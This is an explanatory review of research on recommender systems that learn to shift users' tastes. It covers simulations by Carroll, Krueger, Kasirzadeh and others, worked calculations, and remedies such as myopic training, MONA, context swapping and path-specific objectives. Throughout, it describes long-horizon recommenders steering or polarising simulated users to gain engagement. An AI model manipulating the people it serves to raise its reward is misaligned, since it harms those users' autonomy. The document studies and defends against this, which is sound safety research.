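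A user's engagement with an item is the dot product of taste and item, which on this circle is the cosine of the angle between them. An item that matches her taste exactly scores 1, one 60 degrees away scores 0.5, one at right angles scores 0 and the opposite item scores −1. Users pick exactly one item from every feed, so the recommender can gain only if their picks match their tastes more closely, whereas the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment can gain by getting more clicks. Carroll and colleagues concede that the forced choice is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to pick nothing.

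A feed consists of 36 shares, one for each bin. A user with taste u picks an item x from feed s with a probability proportional to

s(x) · e^(β x·u)

where s(x) is the share of the feed that x takes up. This is the conditional logit model, with β as the user's consistency and an extra factor for abundance. If the feed contains equal amounts of everything and β is 1, she is about 7 times as likely to pick an item exactly to her taste as its opposite. If β is 4, she is almost 3,000 times as likely to.

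### Where the easy tastes come from

In this simulation, β depends on where the user's taste lies. It has a local peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees.

The choice formula gives the value of these peaks to a recommender. Average engagement is 0.45 for a user at 80 degrees and 0.86 for a user at 270 degrees when the feed has equal shares of everything. It rises to 0.74 and 0.89 when the recommender centres the feed on each user's taste, with a standard deviation of 60 degrees. Personalising the feed shrinks the advantage of the user at 270 degrees from 0.42 to 0.15 per pick, because a narrow feed contains fewer poor matches for a user to choose carelessly. The remaining advantage gives the recommender an incentive to move users towards 270 degrees.

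The design separates predictability from the other things that can make a taste easy to satisfy. All tastes are equally strong because each has length 1, and none is better supplied than another because content is spread evenly around the circle. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), a short earlier version of the 2022 paper, gives changing preferences "in ways that make users more predictable" as its example of manipulation. This is close to the claim in *Human Compatible*, and Russell co-wrote the 2022 paper. The experiment has no bearing on Russell's further remark that people with extreme views are more predictable, because a circle has no ends and a user at 270 degrees is no more extreme than one at 130.

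Carroll and colleagues put the peaks there to show the incentive to make users predictable. They offer no measurements of whether people with some tastes choose more consistently than people with other tastes, or by how much.

### People who choose what to like

The rule for how tastes change comes from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, propose that people adopt worldviews, which then shape how they judge their experiences. Someone considering a new worldview asks what she would do if she held it. She then judges that action twice, once by the new worldview and once by the one she has now. If w is her current worldview and w′ the candidate, the candidate's value over one period is

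(1 − λ) U(w′, z(w′)) + λ U(w, z(w′))

where z(w′) is the best action according to w′, and U(w, a) is the satisfaction that worldview w assigns to action a. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, says how much her present outlook counts.

Suppose a music lover gets 10 units of satisfaction from a concert and 2 from a hike. If she became an outdoor type, she would get 3 from a concert and 12 from a hike. Keeping her present tastes is worth 10. If she changed them, she would go hiking, which she values at 12(1 − λ) + 2λ, where λ is the weight she gives her present tastes. With λ at 0.9, that comes to 3, so she stays a music lover. She would change only if λ were below 0.2.

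Now suppose the concert hall closes, so she will be hiking whatever her outlook. Remaining a music lover is worth 2 and becoming an outdoor type is worth 3, so she changes even with λ at 0.9. When the hall reopens, returning to her old outlook would be worth only 3.7, against 12 for keeping her new one, so she keeps it.

Bernheim and colleagues prove a more general version of this for people who look ahead over their whole future. In one case, people choose between two actions, and neither worldview makes them happier under both. Banning one action for long enough leads a person to adopt the worldview that suits the other, and she keeps it after the ban ends. A tax or subsidy has the same effect if it is large enough to dictate what she does for the same period. A recommender that controls what people can easily find has a similar role to whoever imposes the ban.

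Carroll and colleagues adapt this rule by replacing worldviews with tastes and actions with picks from a feed. Their users look only one step ahead and choose their next taste with some randomness, using another logit rule. The main addition is that users expect future feeds to be an exaggerated version of the current one. To model this, Carroll and colleagues cube each item type's share of the current feed and rescale the results to add up to 1, so a type with twice the share of another seems eight times as likely to appear next time. They justify this by availability bias, people's habit of overestimating whatever comes to mind easily.

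This exaggeration gives the recommender a good deal of power over the user. A feed with a standard deviation of 60 degrees still contains some content of every type, but the user expects the next feed to have a standard deviation of only about 35 degrees, so she prepares for a narrower range of content than she is being shown.

### What holds a simulated user back

The rule that Carroll and colleagues publish differs from the original in one important respect. It values a candidate taste u′ at the average of

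λ(x·u) + (1 − λ)(x·u′)

over the items x in the expected feed. The next item comes straight from the feed, regardless of which taste the user adopts. In Bernheim's formula it is the item that the new taste would choose.

Taken literally, the published rule gives users no memory. The term with the old taste u has the same value for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one the user adopts, and λ only controls how random the change is. The two peaks in β don't affect how tastes change either, because the rule involves no choice. If the feed had equal shares of everything, all 36 tastes would have a value of zero and users would jump to a random point on the circle at every step.

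The reported results are very different from that. Users who see random items drift toward 80 degrees, and Carroll and colleagues explain that the peaks attract users because people who act less randomly get more out of their feeds. So their program probably has the user choose the next item using the candidate taste, as in the original theory.

With that correction, a calculation reproduces the direction of the drift. Suppose a user is at 130 degrees, near where the simulated users start, and expects a feed with equal shares of everything. With λ at 0.9, as in the experiment, adopting a taste of 80 degrees is worth 0.30 to her. Adopting a taste of 270 degrees, which would benefit the recommender most, is worth −0.51 to her because her future self would pick items she now dislikes.

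The simulated users are inflexible, because λ is the weight on the old taste and theirs is 0.9. Carroll and colleagues call λ the user's flexibility, which can mislead, since in the proofs by Bernheim and colleagues a person with the highest λ is the least flexible.

A recommender can still move them, for the same reason that closing the concert hall works. If a user at 130 degrees expects to see only items at 200 degrees, she will make the same pick whatever taste she adopts, so her old taste gives her no reason to prefer one over another. Keeping her taste is worth 0.34 and adopting a taste of 200 degrees is worth 0.41, so she switches. A feed of items at 270 degrees then gives her the same choice again. Two such moves take her to a taste she would have rejected at the start. The recommender in the experiment has no feeds as narrow as these, so its users are harder to move and need more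 steps.

### Training two recommenders on the same users

Carroll and colleagues draw users' initial tastes from a normal distribution with a mean of 130 degrees and a standard deviation of 20. At each of the ten steps in a run, the recommender chooses among six feeds. The feeds are centred about 60 degrees apart around the circle, and each has a standard deviation of 60 degrees.

The training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that improves a neural network's choices while limiting how much each update changes the policy. The network has a memory, so it can use the history of feeds and picks. The long-horizon recommender's discount factor of 0.99 has little effect over a run this short, because the tenth pick still counts for 91 per cent as much as the first.

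In the main comparison, both recommenders train directly on the simulated users, without the penalties for shifting tastes that the paper later proposes. The table gives total engagement per run, averaged over 1,000 runs, with standard errors below 0.1. The second and third rows show how the items users picked score under tastes other than the ones the users had at the time.

| Tastes used to judge the picks | Myopic | Long-horizon |
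|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time of each pick | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes she would have had with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender gets 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one. Its average pick scores 0.75, the same as an item about 41 degrees from the user's taste. The myopic recommender's average pick scores 0.57, the same as an item about 55 degrees away.

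Plots of the users' tastes over time show where the extra engagement comes from. With random items, tastes stay fairly spread out and drift toward the lower peak at 80 degrees. With the long-horizon recommender, they move the other way and gather near the higher peak at 270 degrees. Early exploration could also raise engagement, but it would not gather users who began near 130 degrees in one distant region. That engagement rises while users gather at the taste that yields the most of it is good evidence that this recommender steers users' tastes.

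This is a stronger test than Kasirzadeh and Evans's, because the two recommenders have the same feeds and users and differ only in whether later engagement counts.

### What a negative score means

A score below zero means that the items users pick would, on balance, have had negative value under their initial tastes, or under the tastes they would have developed with random items. It does not mean that users dislike their picks. The long-horizon recommender's users are the more satisfied of the two groups when judged by their tastes at the time they pick.

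Over ten picks, a total can range from −10 to 10. The −0.08 is probably near zero because early picks that suited the user's initial tastes cancel out later ones that she would originally have disliked, rather than because she would have been indifferent throughout. The first pick scores the same under initial and present tastes because tastes have not yet moved. If a user who has reached 270 degrees by the end picks an item that exactly matches her taste, it scores 1 under that taste but −0.77 under her initial taste of 130 degrees.

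The total also depends on whether the user chooses items with her old tastes or her new ones. A user whose taste has moved to 270 degrees picks different items from a feed than she would have at 130. Offered the same ten feeds, her original self would have picked items she liked better and scored above −0.08. The total measures how far the moved user's consumption has departed from her old tastes, which is not quite the same as how badly the recommender would have served someone whose tastes stayed the same.

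Some gap between the first and third rows would appear even for a recommender with no influence on users, because tastes in this simulation change partly at random. Two runs of the same user with the same random items would end with somewhat different tastes, and each run's picks would suit the user's tastes in that run better than the user's tastes in the other. But this randomness affects both recommenders, so it is unlikely to explain why the gap is 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender and 3.70 for the myopic one.

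In this model, the recommender's reward is the same quantity as the value the user gets from an item, and users adopt a new taste because they expect it to bring them more of that value. By this measure, users whose tastes shift are better off. Carroll and colleagues reject the measure because engagement is not the same as actual value, and they don't think the higher peak is necessarily a better place to end up. They ask how the result would look if the circle represented political opinion.

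### The myopic recommender moves users too

The myopic recommender's users also shift toward 270 degrees, though less strongly. Their picks score 5.71 by their current tastes and 1.99 by their initial ones, a gap of 3.72. The gap for the long-horizon recommender is 7.57. If the difference between the two gaps is a fair measure of steering, about half of the long-horizon recommender's gap would have appeared without steering.

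Random items would probably have produced part of the myopic recommender's gap, since they also draw users away from 130 degrees. But they draw users toward 80 degrees, the opposite way, so the direction must come from the recommender.

The myopic recommender has no incentive to push users toward 270 degrees, so they probably drift there because a personalised feed gives them less reason to keep their current tastes. A user who sees every kind of item, and expects to go on seeing them, has much to lose by adopting a taste that would choose differently, but a user whose feed contains mainly the things she currently likes has less to lose, so her taste can drift. The myopic recommender then adjusts the feed to her new taste. Users who drift near 270 degrees tend to stay because that is where they get the most from a feed.

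*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* cites this as a reason not to rely on keeping recommenders myopic for safety, since even a myopic system can produce systematic shifts that nobody wanted. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service showed the same weakness. The two simulations have quite different rules for how tastes change, so the agreement between them makes it more plausible that myopic training fails to prevent drift in general. It is little evidence of how large the drift would be for real people.

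### A setting in which steering pays

Several features of the setting, which Carroll and colleagues chose so that steering would pay, help the long-horizon recommender.

The recommender in this experiment has more information than one on a real platform would. At every step it receives the current feed, the user's last pick, and a set of estimates of the user's hidden tastes, including how they would have changed if the user had been shown random items. The program calculates these estimates from the true rules by which users choose and change, and they are the best anyone could make from the user's history. Carroll and colleagues supply them to speed up training, and correctly note that they leave the best policy unchanged. But a recommender on a real platform would have to learn how people change from clicks alone, and this experiment doesn't test whether it could. Kasirzadeh and Evans's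 recommender did learn from clicks alone, though with only five readers.

The reward also gives the recommender information that no platform can observe. It is the user's expected engagement, meaning how well a pick suits her hidden taste. A platform sees which item she picked, but counting picks would give the recommender nothing to improve in a simulation where everyone picks exactly one item every time.

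Users' tastes also change fast, moving an average of 14 degrees per pick to get from 130 to 270 degrees in ten picks. In the news service of Krueger and colleagues, a large change in interest takes hundreds of showings. The two rates can't be compared directly, because neither simulation ties its steps to days or weeks of real use. But speed affects whether steering is worthwhile, since the recommender has to show some less suitable feeds on the way and recover the loss before the run ends. If tastes moved a tenth as fast, a ten-step run would probably end before the recommender gained anything from steering, so it would have little reason to lead users toward 270 degrees, even with the same discount factor of 0.99.

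Carroll and colleagues started all users near 130 degrees to make the results easier to interpret. This starting point lies between the two peaks, closer to the lower one, so random items and the long-horizon recommender send users in opposite directions. If users had started at 250 degrees, the higher peak would have been the nearest one, and random items would probably have drawn them there too. The recommender would still have steered users toward 270 degrees, but its effect on their tastes would have been much harder to distinguish from the change that happens without it.

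## Remedies tested on simulated users

Researchers can also use a remedy for steering to test how much of the drift in users' preferences is due to the incentive to steer. If they remove the incentive and leave the simulated users unchanged, any reduction in drift is due to removing the incentive, and the rest of the drift comes from how the users respond to ordinary recommendations.

### Myopic training and context swapping

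The simplest remedy, myopic training, nearly always worked in Krueger and colleagues' two unit tests until selection among learners brought the incentive back. They then tried to remove that incentive with a method they call context swapping.

Context swapping runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. In the prisoner's dilemma test, a learner that cooperates still loses half a point, but the full point it creates goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating helps a rival at selection. If there are more copies than steps between selections, selection happens before any learner returns to a copy it has altered.

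In both unit tests, context swapping made the learners behave much as they did without selection. The main exception was populations of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping also stopped the myopic Q-learner from learning to cooperate.

In the simulated news service, context swapping made no noticeable difference to how fast or how far users changed when there was selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because copies of the environment diverge and the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test, swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning. But training on many different audiences eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and users' tastes then drifted further than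 they did with no remedy.

The unit tests were also easier because the effect of a move lasts only one round, so it is gone by the time a learner returns. In the news service, a change in taste persists, and each of the 20 recommenders returns to the same audience every 20 steps, so it can benefit from changes it caused earlier. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that swapping only weakens the incentive.

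*MONA* (2025), which isn't about recommenders, introduces a newer form of myopic training in which a system is trained on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's approval of that step. It uses a causal influence diagram to prove that such a system has an incentive to control the state and rewards of the current step but not those of later steps. A system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them. The proof covers a single learner's objective, so it doesn't rule out the kind of selection that undid myopic training in the unit tests.

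Shortening the horizon can also make things worse. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A recommender that counts only the next response always chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it because of the lost trust. Whether a short horizon protects users therefore depends on whether the harm eventually reduces engagement.

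### Penalising picks that other tastes would reject

Carroll and colleagues kept the long horizon and changed the reward. They chose two changes of taste that they trust, which they call safe shifts, and penalise a recommender for departing from them, without trying to say which changes are bad. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial tastes. The other is the natural preference shift, which is how her tastes would have changed if she had seen random items.

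The penalty depends on what users pick. Let E be the total engagement of a user's picks judged by her tastes at the time, E₀ the value of the same picks judged by her initial tastes, and Eₙ their value judged by her natural tastes. The distance from each safe shift is E − E₀ or E − Eₙ, and the recommender maximises

E − ν₁(E − E₀) − ν₂(E − Eₙ) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁E₀ + ν₂Eₙ

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. With both at one third, the three terms count equally, which is the weighting in the experiment. The recommender is then trying to satisfy three versions of the user at once: the present one, the original one and the one who saw random items.

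The users, feeds and training method were the same as in the unpenalised comparison. The totals again cover ten picks, and rounding causes the small discrepancies in the sums.

| Tastes used to judge the picks | Long-horizon, no penalty | Long-horizon, penalised | Myopic, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of each pick | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.20 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 | 3.61 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 | 3.10 |
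| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 12.90 |

The increase from −0.08 to 6.21 came without any change to the users, so the long-horizon recommender must have been drawing them toward 270 degrees because its reward favoured doing so. With the penalty in place, the long horizon raised the sum from 12.90 to 16.05, so it was not harmful in itself.

The sum is weaker evidence that the remedy is good for users, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. Its rise from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked. The ranking does not depend much on the equal weights, since the unpenalised recommender would score higher only if engagement counted more than five times as much as each of the other terms. But someone who rejects initial and natural tastes as standards has no reason to accept the sum at any weighting. Plots of the users' tastes provide a separate check, and Carroll and colleagues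 report that tastes stay closer to both standards under the penalised recommender.

They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement falls by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The myopic recommender gets 5.71 with no penalty, so a platform would lose more engagement by adopting the penalty than by abandoning long-horizon training.

The penalised recommender's users also pick items that suit their initial tastes (6.21) better than their present ones (5.28). The two figures would be equal if their tastes had not changed, so tastes still moved, and the feed did not fully follow them. The difference of −0.93 is supposed to measure distance from initial tastes, but because it is negative, the objective counts it as a bonus.

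A recommender could get a similar result by showing the same feed throughout. A user who picked at random from a feed centred on her initial taste would score about 5.8 over ten picks, judged by that taste, and a slightly choosy user would score more. This suggests that the penalty works largely by keeping the feed close to users' initial tastes. That is reassuring if the recommender changed their tastes, but less so if they changed their minds for their own reasons.

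Natural tastes are meant to allow for such changes. Ideally, they would be the tastes of a user who could see and take in all the available content. Showing random items is a substitute that at least removes the recommender's choices. In this simulation, however, random items lead users toward 80 degrees because the researchers put a peak there, so the standard depends on the assumed dynamics. Carroll and colleagues also accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that using it will penalise some harmless recommenders.

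### Withholding credit for changed tastes

Farquhar and colleagues want a recommender to have no incentive to change users' tastes or to preserve them. They call part of an environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and they treat users' tastes as delicate. Their remedy, the path-specific objective, counts only the reward that an action brings without going through the delicate part. The designer calculates how much reward the action would bring if tastes developed as they would have under some default action.

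Path-specific objectives have been illustrated with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1. The short path brings 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person would still be there after a push, which makes it worth 0, so it takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender trained this way would adapt when a user's tastes changed but would gain nothing from changing them itself.

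The designer must decide what users' tastes would have been under the default. Farquhar and colleagues tried three answers in the simulated news service: holding tastes at their starting values, simulating them under random recommendations, and assuming that each user type's preference for its favourite topic grew slightly at every step. The first is equivalent to a frozen preference model, which researchers fit once to a person's preferences and then use to reward the system. Because each recommender already trained on one step at a time, the remedy changed only the score used for selection.

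The rerun kept the original numbers of user types, article types and recommenders, and lasted 2,000 steps. Unlike the original, it made ten recommendations per step and let clicks depend on interest in the article shown. Across 100 random seeds, all three versions of the remedy reduced the drift in tastes by similar amounts, though the one with the simulated random baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy was about the same as without the remedy. Loyalty changed as fast as before, as the researchers intended.

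Preferences still drifted because the path-specific objective could remove only the drift that came from selection rewarding changed tastes. Random recommendations and accurate ones each still caused drift.

The experiment measures how far tastes move but not in which direction, so the drift under random recommendations can't simply be subtracted from the drift under other recommenders. Under the published rule, random recommendations raise interest in every topic about equally, which makes tastes more even, while accurate ones concentrate interest on a single topic. Both effects count as drift, but only the concentration resembles the narrowing that critics of recommenders worry about.

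Farquhar and colleagues explain the remaining drift by distinguishing manipulable states from unstable ones. A state is manipulable if deliberate action can easily harm it, and unstable if actions aimed at something else can also easily harm it. A puzzle box is manipulable but stable, because it opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. Removing an incentive is enough to protect something like the puzzle box, but not users' interests in the news service, where every recommendation raises interest in its topic.

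Whether people's tastes are stable in this sense is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people meet influences from many directions and can think critically about them. They also say tastes could be unstable if the content that most interests someone with a given outlook also radicalises her. A recommender designed only to interest her would then radicalise her, even without an incentive to do so.

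Applying the method outside a simulation raises further problems. Experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effects beyond a single step, so the designer must make assumptions about how tastes would have developed. The designer also has to observe tastes at least partly and decide which parts of the user count as tastes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes the general approach as optimising with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which a system's outputs don't affect certain parts of the user. It warns that it is often unclear which causal diagram fits a given training setup.

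### The search for a neutral baseline

All these standards compare a user with another version of herself, such as the person she was or would have become. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that no such comparison is neutral. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) extends the usual model of reinforcement learning so that actions can change the person's reward function as well as the state of the world. The designer then has to choose which of the person's reward functions to use in evaluating each step.

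One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth 100. A system that judges each step by Bob's tastes at the time, as recommenders trained on clicks do, will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for cases where a user can switch from one reward function to another but not back. If the second allows a higher average reward in the long run, a system that looks far enough ahead will always cause the switch. The incentive to steer therefore comes from assuming that a more rewarding taste exists and that the system can lead the user to it.

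Judging by initial tastes protects Bob only if he starts out uninterested. If he is already a believer when the designers measure his tastes, the best policy keeps him one and draws him back if he loses interest. This is a practical difficulty on an existing platform. Carroll and colleagues note that earlier recommenders have already influenced its users. They propose estimating what users were like before that influence, but the estimate requires a model of how tastes change.

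Using natural tastes as the standard avoids holding people to their initial tastes, but it also gives no credit for helping someone improve on what would have happened anyway. It can even favour changing a person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would come to hate the life if he took it up. Left alone, he would never try and would keep the ambition, so his initial and natural tastes both favour pushing him into poetry. Two of the three terms in the penalised objective would therefore support a change that the penalty was supposed to discourage.

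Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits questionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their own most cautious proposal accepts a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. A recommender also has to show something, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean for one. They assume an inactive policy exists and say designers should be especially careful where they can't specify one.

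The choice can't be made from the mathematics alone, because the same numbers fit stories that call for opposite judgments. The paper shows this by keeping the structure of Bob's example and changing the story so that the influence looks desirable.

The choice of baseline can considerably change the value assigned to the same feed. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the penalised recommender's picks were worth 6.21 by initial tastes and 4.57 by natural ones. The three baselines in the news service gave similar results, but tastes change more slowly there.

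In a more modest reply to their own argument, Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes. They suggest that designers might aim for trade-offs that are acceptable in the same sense. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. They consider the rule requiring approval from every reward function too conservative, and would instead allow influence up to a limit, measured against a baseline policy. The choice of baseline then matters less, but someone still has to choose both the baseline and the limit.

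Kanwal and Tran add other conditions, including that the person should endorse the outcome by the preferences she ends up with. That condition alone would offer little protection, because in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the users whose preferences the long-horizon recommender shifted most were also the most satisfied with their picks at the time. The proposal therefore relies on its limit on influence to catch steering, and Kanwal and Tran have not yet tested it in an experiment.

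### Remedies that rely on how users react

Other researchers try to limit harmful content. This requires deciding which content is harmful, but that is easier than deciding which tastes people ought to have. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) balance clicks against the consumption of harmful content while users' interests evolve. In a film recommendation simulation that starts from real data, their policies did better than the alternatives on both measures.

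Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, test a change in how users behave and keep the recommender the same. Their simulated users notice when their opinions have moved too far from where they began, and they become less likely to click each time this happens. If the recommendations and the opinions of friends are far enough from a user's original view, her probability of clicking falls to zero in the long run, and the recommender no longer influences her directly. Because she also consumes less, the strategy benefits only users who care enough about keeping their opinions.

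The remedy works because the model pulls users' opinions back toward their original ones. Suppose that, leaving out the influence of friends, a user's next opinion gives a weight of 0.4 to her original opinion, 0.2 to her current one and 0.4 to the recommendation. If her original opinion is 0 and she clicks on a recommendation at 1 every time, her opinion settles at 0.5. If she then stops clicking, the recommendation drops out and the other two weights grow to two thirds and one third. Her opinion falls to 0.17 after one step and 0.06 after two.

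Simulated readers in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment could not protect themselves this way, because opposing articles harden their views even when they don't click on them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh justify the pull with hedonic adaptation, the idea that people return to a baseline after a temporary change, but whether the remedy succeeds still depends on an assumption about the user.

Boredom has a similar effect in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), which tests a method against filter bubbles in a simulator called KuaiSim. Simulated users can respond to up to 20 recommendations per session, but they get bored and leave early if the content is too similar, so a recommender can get more clicks by offering variety. Variety would not bring this gain in Krueger and colleagues' news service, where users never tire of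 a topic.

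## How the result changes with the assumed user

A recommender gains from offering variety if the simulated users get bored, and from polarising them if they harden their views when shown the other side. The table compares the main rules by which policy earns the most reward over a long run and whether a myopic recommender also changes users' tastes.

| How tastes change | Policy that earns most over a long run | Does a myopic recommender change tastes too? |
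|---|---|---|
| People come to like what they see | Repeat what the user likes, or whatever she can come to like most | Yes, sometimes just as far |
| Opposing content hardens views | Find out the user's side, show her the other side, then serve her own | Only by mistake, before it knows her side |
| People adopt tastes that their feed makes convenient | Lead the user in steps toward the tastes that are easiest to serve | Yes, but less far |
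| Repetition bores | Alternate favourites with other items | Yes, it wears out the favourites |
| People resist or choose for themselves | Stay closer to present tastes, since steering achieves less | Less, the more they choose for themselves |

### A break-even point for polarisation

The rule that opposing content hardens views is simple enough to solve on paper. Take the strong left reader from the experiment by Kasirzadeh and Evans, who clicks 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, and suppose the recommender already knows her side. Each right-wing article multiplies her left-wing click rate by p, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. If the recommender shows n right-wing articles first and left-wing ones for the rest of a run of h, it can expect

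0.1n + (h − n) × min(0.4pⁿ, 0.75)

clicks. Over 30 recommendations, never steering her yields 12. With p at 1.1, seven right-wing articles bring her to the ceiling, since 0.4 × 1.1⁷ is 0.78, and the total is 0.7 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95. Six would yield 17.61 and eight 17.30, so seven is the best number.

A smaller p may not repay even one right-wing article. Showing it first costs 0.3 clicks, the difference between her two click rates. In return, it adds 0.4(p − 1) clicks to each of the h − 1 recommendations that follow. It therefore pays if

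0.4(p − 1)(h − 1) > 0.3, which means p > 1 + 0.75/(h − 1).

The break-even value is about 1.026 for a run of 30 and 1.083 for a run of 10.

If showing one right-wing article doesn't increase total clicks, showing several doesn't either. Suppose q is her left-wing click rate when the last right-wing article in a sequence is shown. Replacing that article with a left-wing one gains q − 0.1 clicks immediately and loses at most q(p − 1) on each later recommendation. The ceiling can only reduce this loss. The replacement is worthwhile whenever (p − 1)(h − 1) is less than 1 − 0.1/q, which is at least 0.75 because q starts at 0.4 and only rises. Below the break-even value, the recommender can therefore improve any sequence by replacing all its right-wing articles, one at a time.

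| p | Best number of right-wing articles in 30 | Expected clicks | Best number in 10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 12.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1.02 | 0 | 12.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1.03 | 4 | 12.11 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1.055 | 11 | 14.80 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1.1 | 7 | 17.95 | 2 | 4.07 |

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulator, p averages 1.055. That is well above break-even for their runs of 30 recommendations, but in runs of 14 or fewer the recommender would have no incentive to polarise this reader. If the recommender needs seven recommendations to find out which side she is on, 23 remain and the break-even value rises to 1.034.

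Once a myopic recommender has identified the reader as left-wing, it shows her only left-wing articles and does not change her views. Before then, it may harden them by accident. Each of the three sources has an average click rate of 22 per cent across the five training readers, so a myopic recommender gains nothing by starting with one rather than another.

If p is below 1, right-wing articles moderate the left-wing user's tastes. With p at 0.9, starting with one right-wing article cuts her expected total clicks from 12 to 10.54, and starting with seven cuts it to 5.10. Once her side has been identified, both myopic and long-horizon recommenders show her only left-wing articles, so her tastes don't change. Until then, the long-horizon recommender has a stronger incentive to avoid right-wing articles, because its objective includes the full loss of 1.46 clicks from showing one by mistake,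 while the myopic objective includes only the immediate loss of 0.3.

In this version, the two standards that Carroll and colleagues use for safe shifts also give different results. The first compares the reader with her initial tastes, and by that standard she has not changed. The second, natural preference shift, compares her with what she would have become if shown random items. Those would have included about ten right-wing articles and lowered her left-wing click rate to about 14 per cent, so by this standard the recommender has kept her far more partisan.

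### When people come to like what they see

Exposure that breeds liking looks like the clearest case for steering, but it can leave a long-horizon recommender with almost nothing to gain. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern score how much a user likes an item as Carroll and colleagues do, by the dot product of her taste u and the item x. After she sees the item, her taste becomes

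u + η(u·x)x

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how impressionable she is. She moves toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes, and the stronger her reaction, the further she moves.

If the recommender keeps showing one item, the tangent of the angle between the user's taste and the item is divided by 1 + η each time. Suppose η is 0.1 and the item is 60 degrees from her taste, so that she values it at 0.5. After ten showings, the angle is 34 degrees and she values the item at 0.83. After 30, the angle is under 6 degrees and the value is almost 1, the highest possible.

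If a recommender keeps repeating any item the simulated user likes even slightly, the reward at each step approaches 1 so quickly that the total shortfall stays below a fixed limit, however long the run lasts. Repetition therefore does as well as an ideal policy that plans ahead, except for a limited loss near the start. A myopic recommender that always picks the item closest to the user's taste gets nearly all the available reward, but it also moves her taste all the way to that item. If many users have the same closest item, their tastes converge on it, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

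When exposure makes users like content more, a recommender has an incentive to steer them only if the effect is stronger for some content than for other content. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a single item can eventually satisfy any user completely, so the recommender gains nothing by leading users to a particular taste. The reader invented at the start clicks more political articles the more of them she sees, but her liking for sport does not grow with exposure, so a recommender gains by steering her toward politics.

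*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interest can grow faster in some items than in others. She has an interest score for each of 100 items and is more likely to click on items with higher scores. Each time she sees an item, her score for it rises by that item's step size if she clicks and falls by the same amount if she doesn't. The recommender shows her five items at a time for 5,000 rounds.

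One recommender in the comparison has the user's exact scores and shows her current favourites, as a perfectly informed myopic system would. Another doesn't use her scores and shows the items with the largest steps. Both push her interests toward extremes, but the second does so much faster. Two recommenders that have to learn from clicks are slower than either, and showing random items is slowest.

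Jiang and colleagues say that choosing items by step size maximises clicks in the long run. But if the user starts out disliking an item, showing it repeatedly will usually make her dislike it more, and their plots show interests both rising and falling under this recommender. The result is better evidence of how fast tastes could change than of what a recommender trained on clicks would learn to do.

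Their items are also independent, so a click on one football video gives no information about the next. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that recommenders work by generalising from one item to similar ones. The paper's recommender describes users and items by a shared set of features, predicts how likely the user is to like each item, and updates its description of her after each response, but does not plan ahead. The simulated user reacts in the direction the system predicts, but a little more strongly. This difference is largest when her preferences are mild and shrinks as they become firm.

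For example, suppose the system estimates that a user of medium sensitivity has a 67 per cent chance of liking a video. Under the published formula, her true chance is then 83 per cent. If the system corrects its estimate to 83 per cent, her true chance rises to 86. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has no stable equilibrium. Its only equilibrium is complete indifference to everything, and the slightest preference moves the user away from it.

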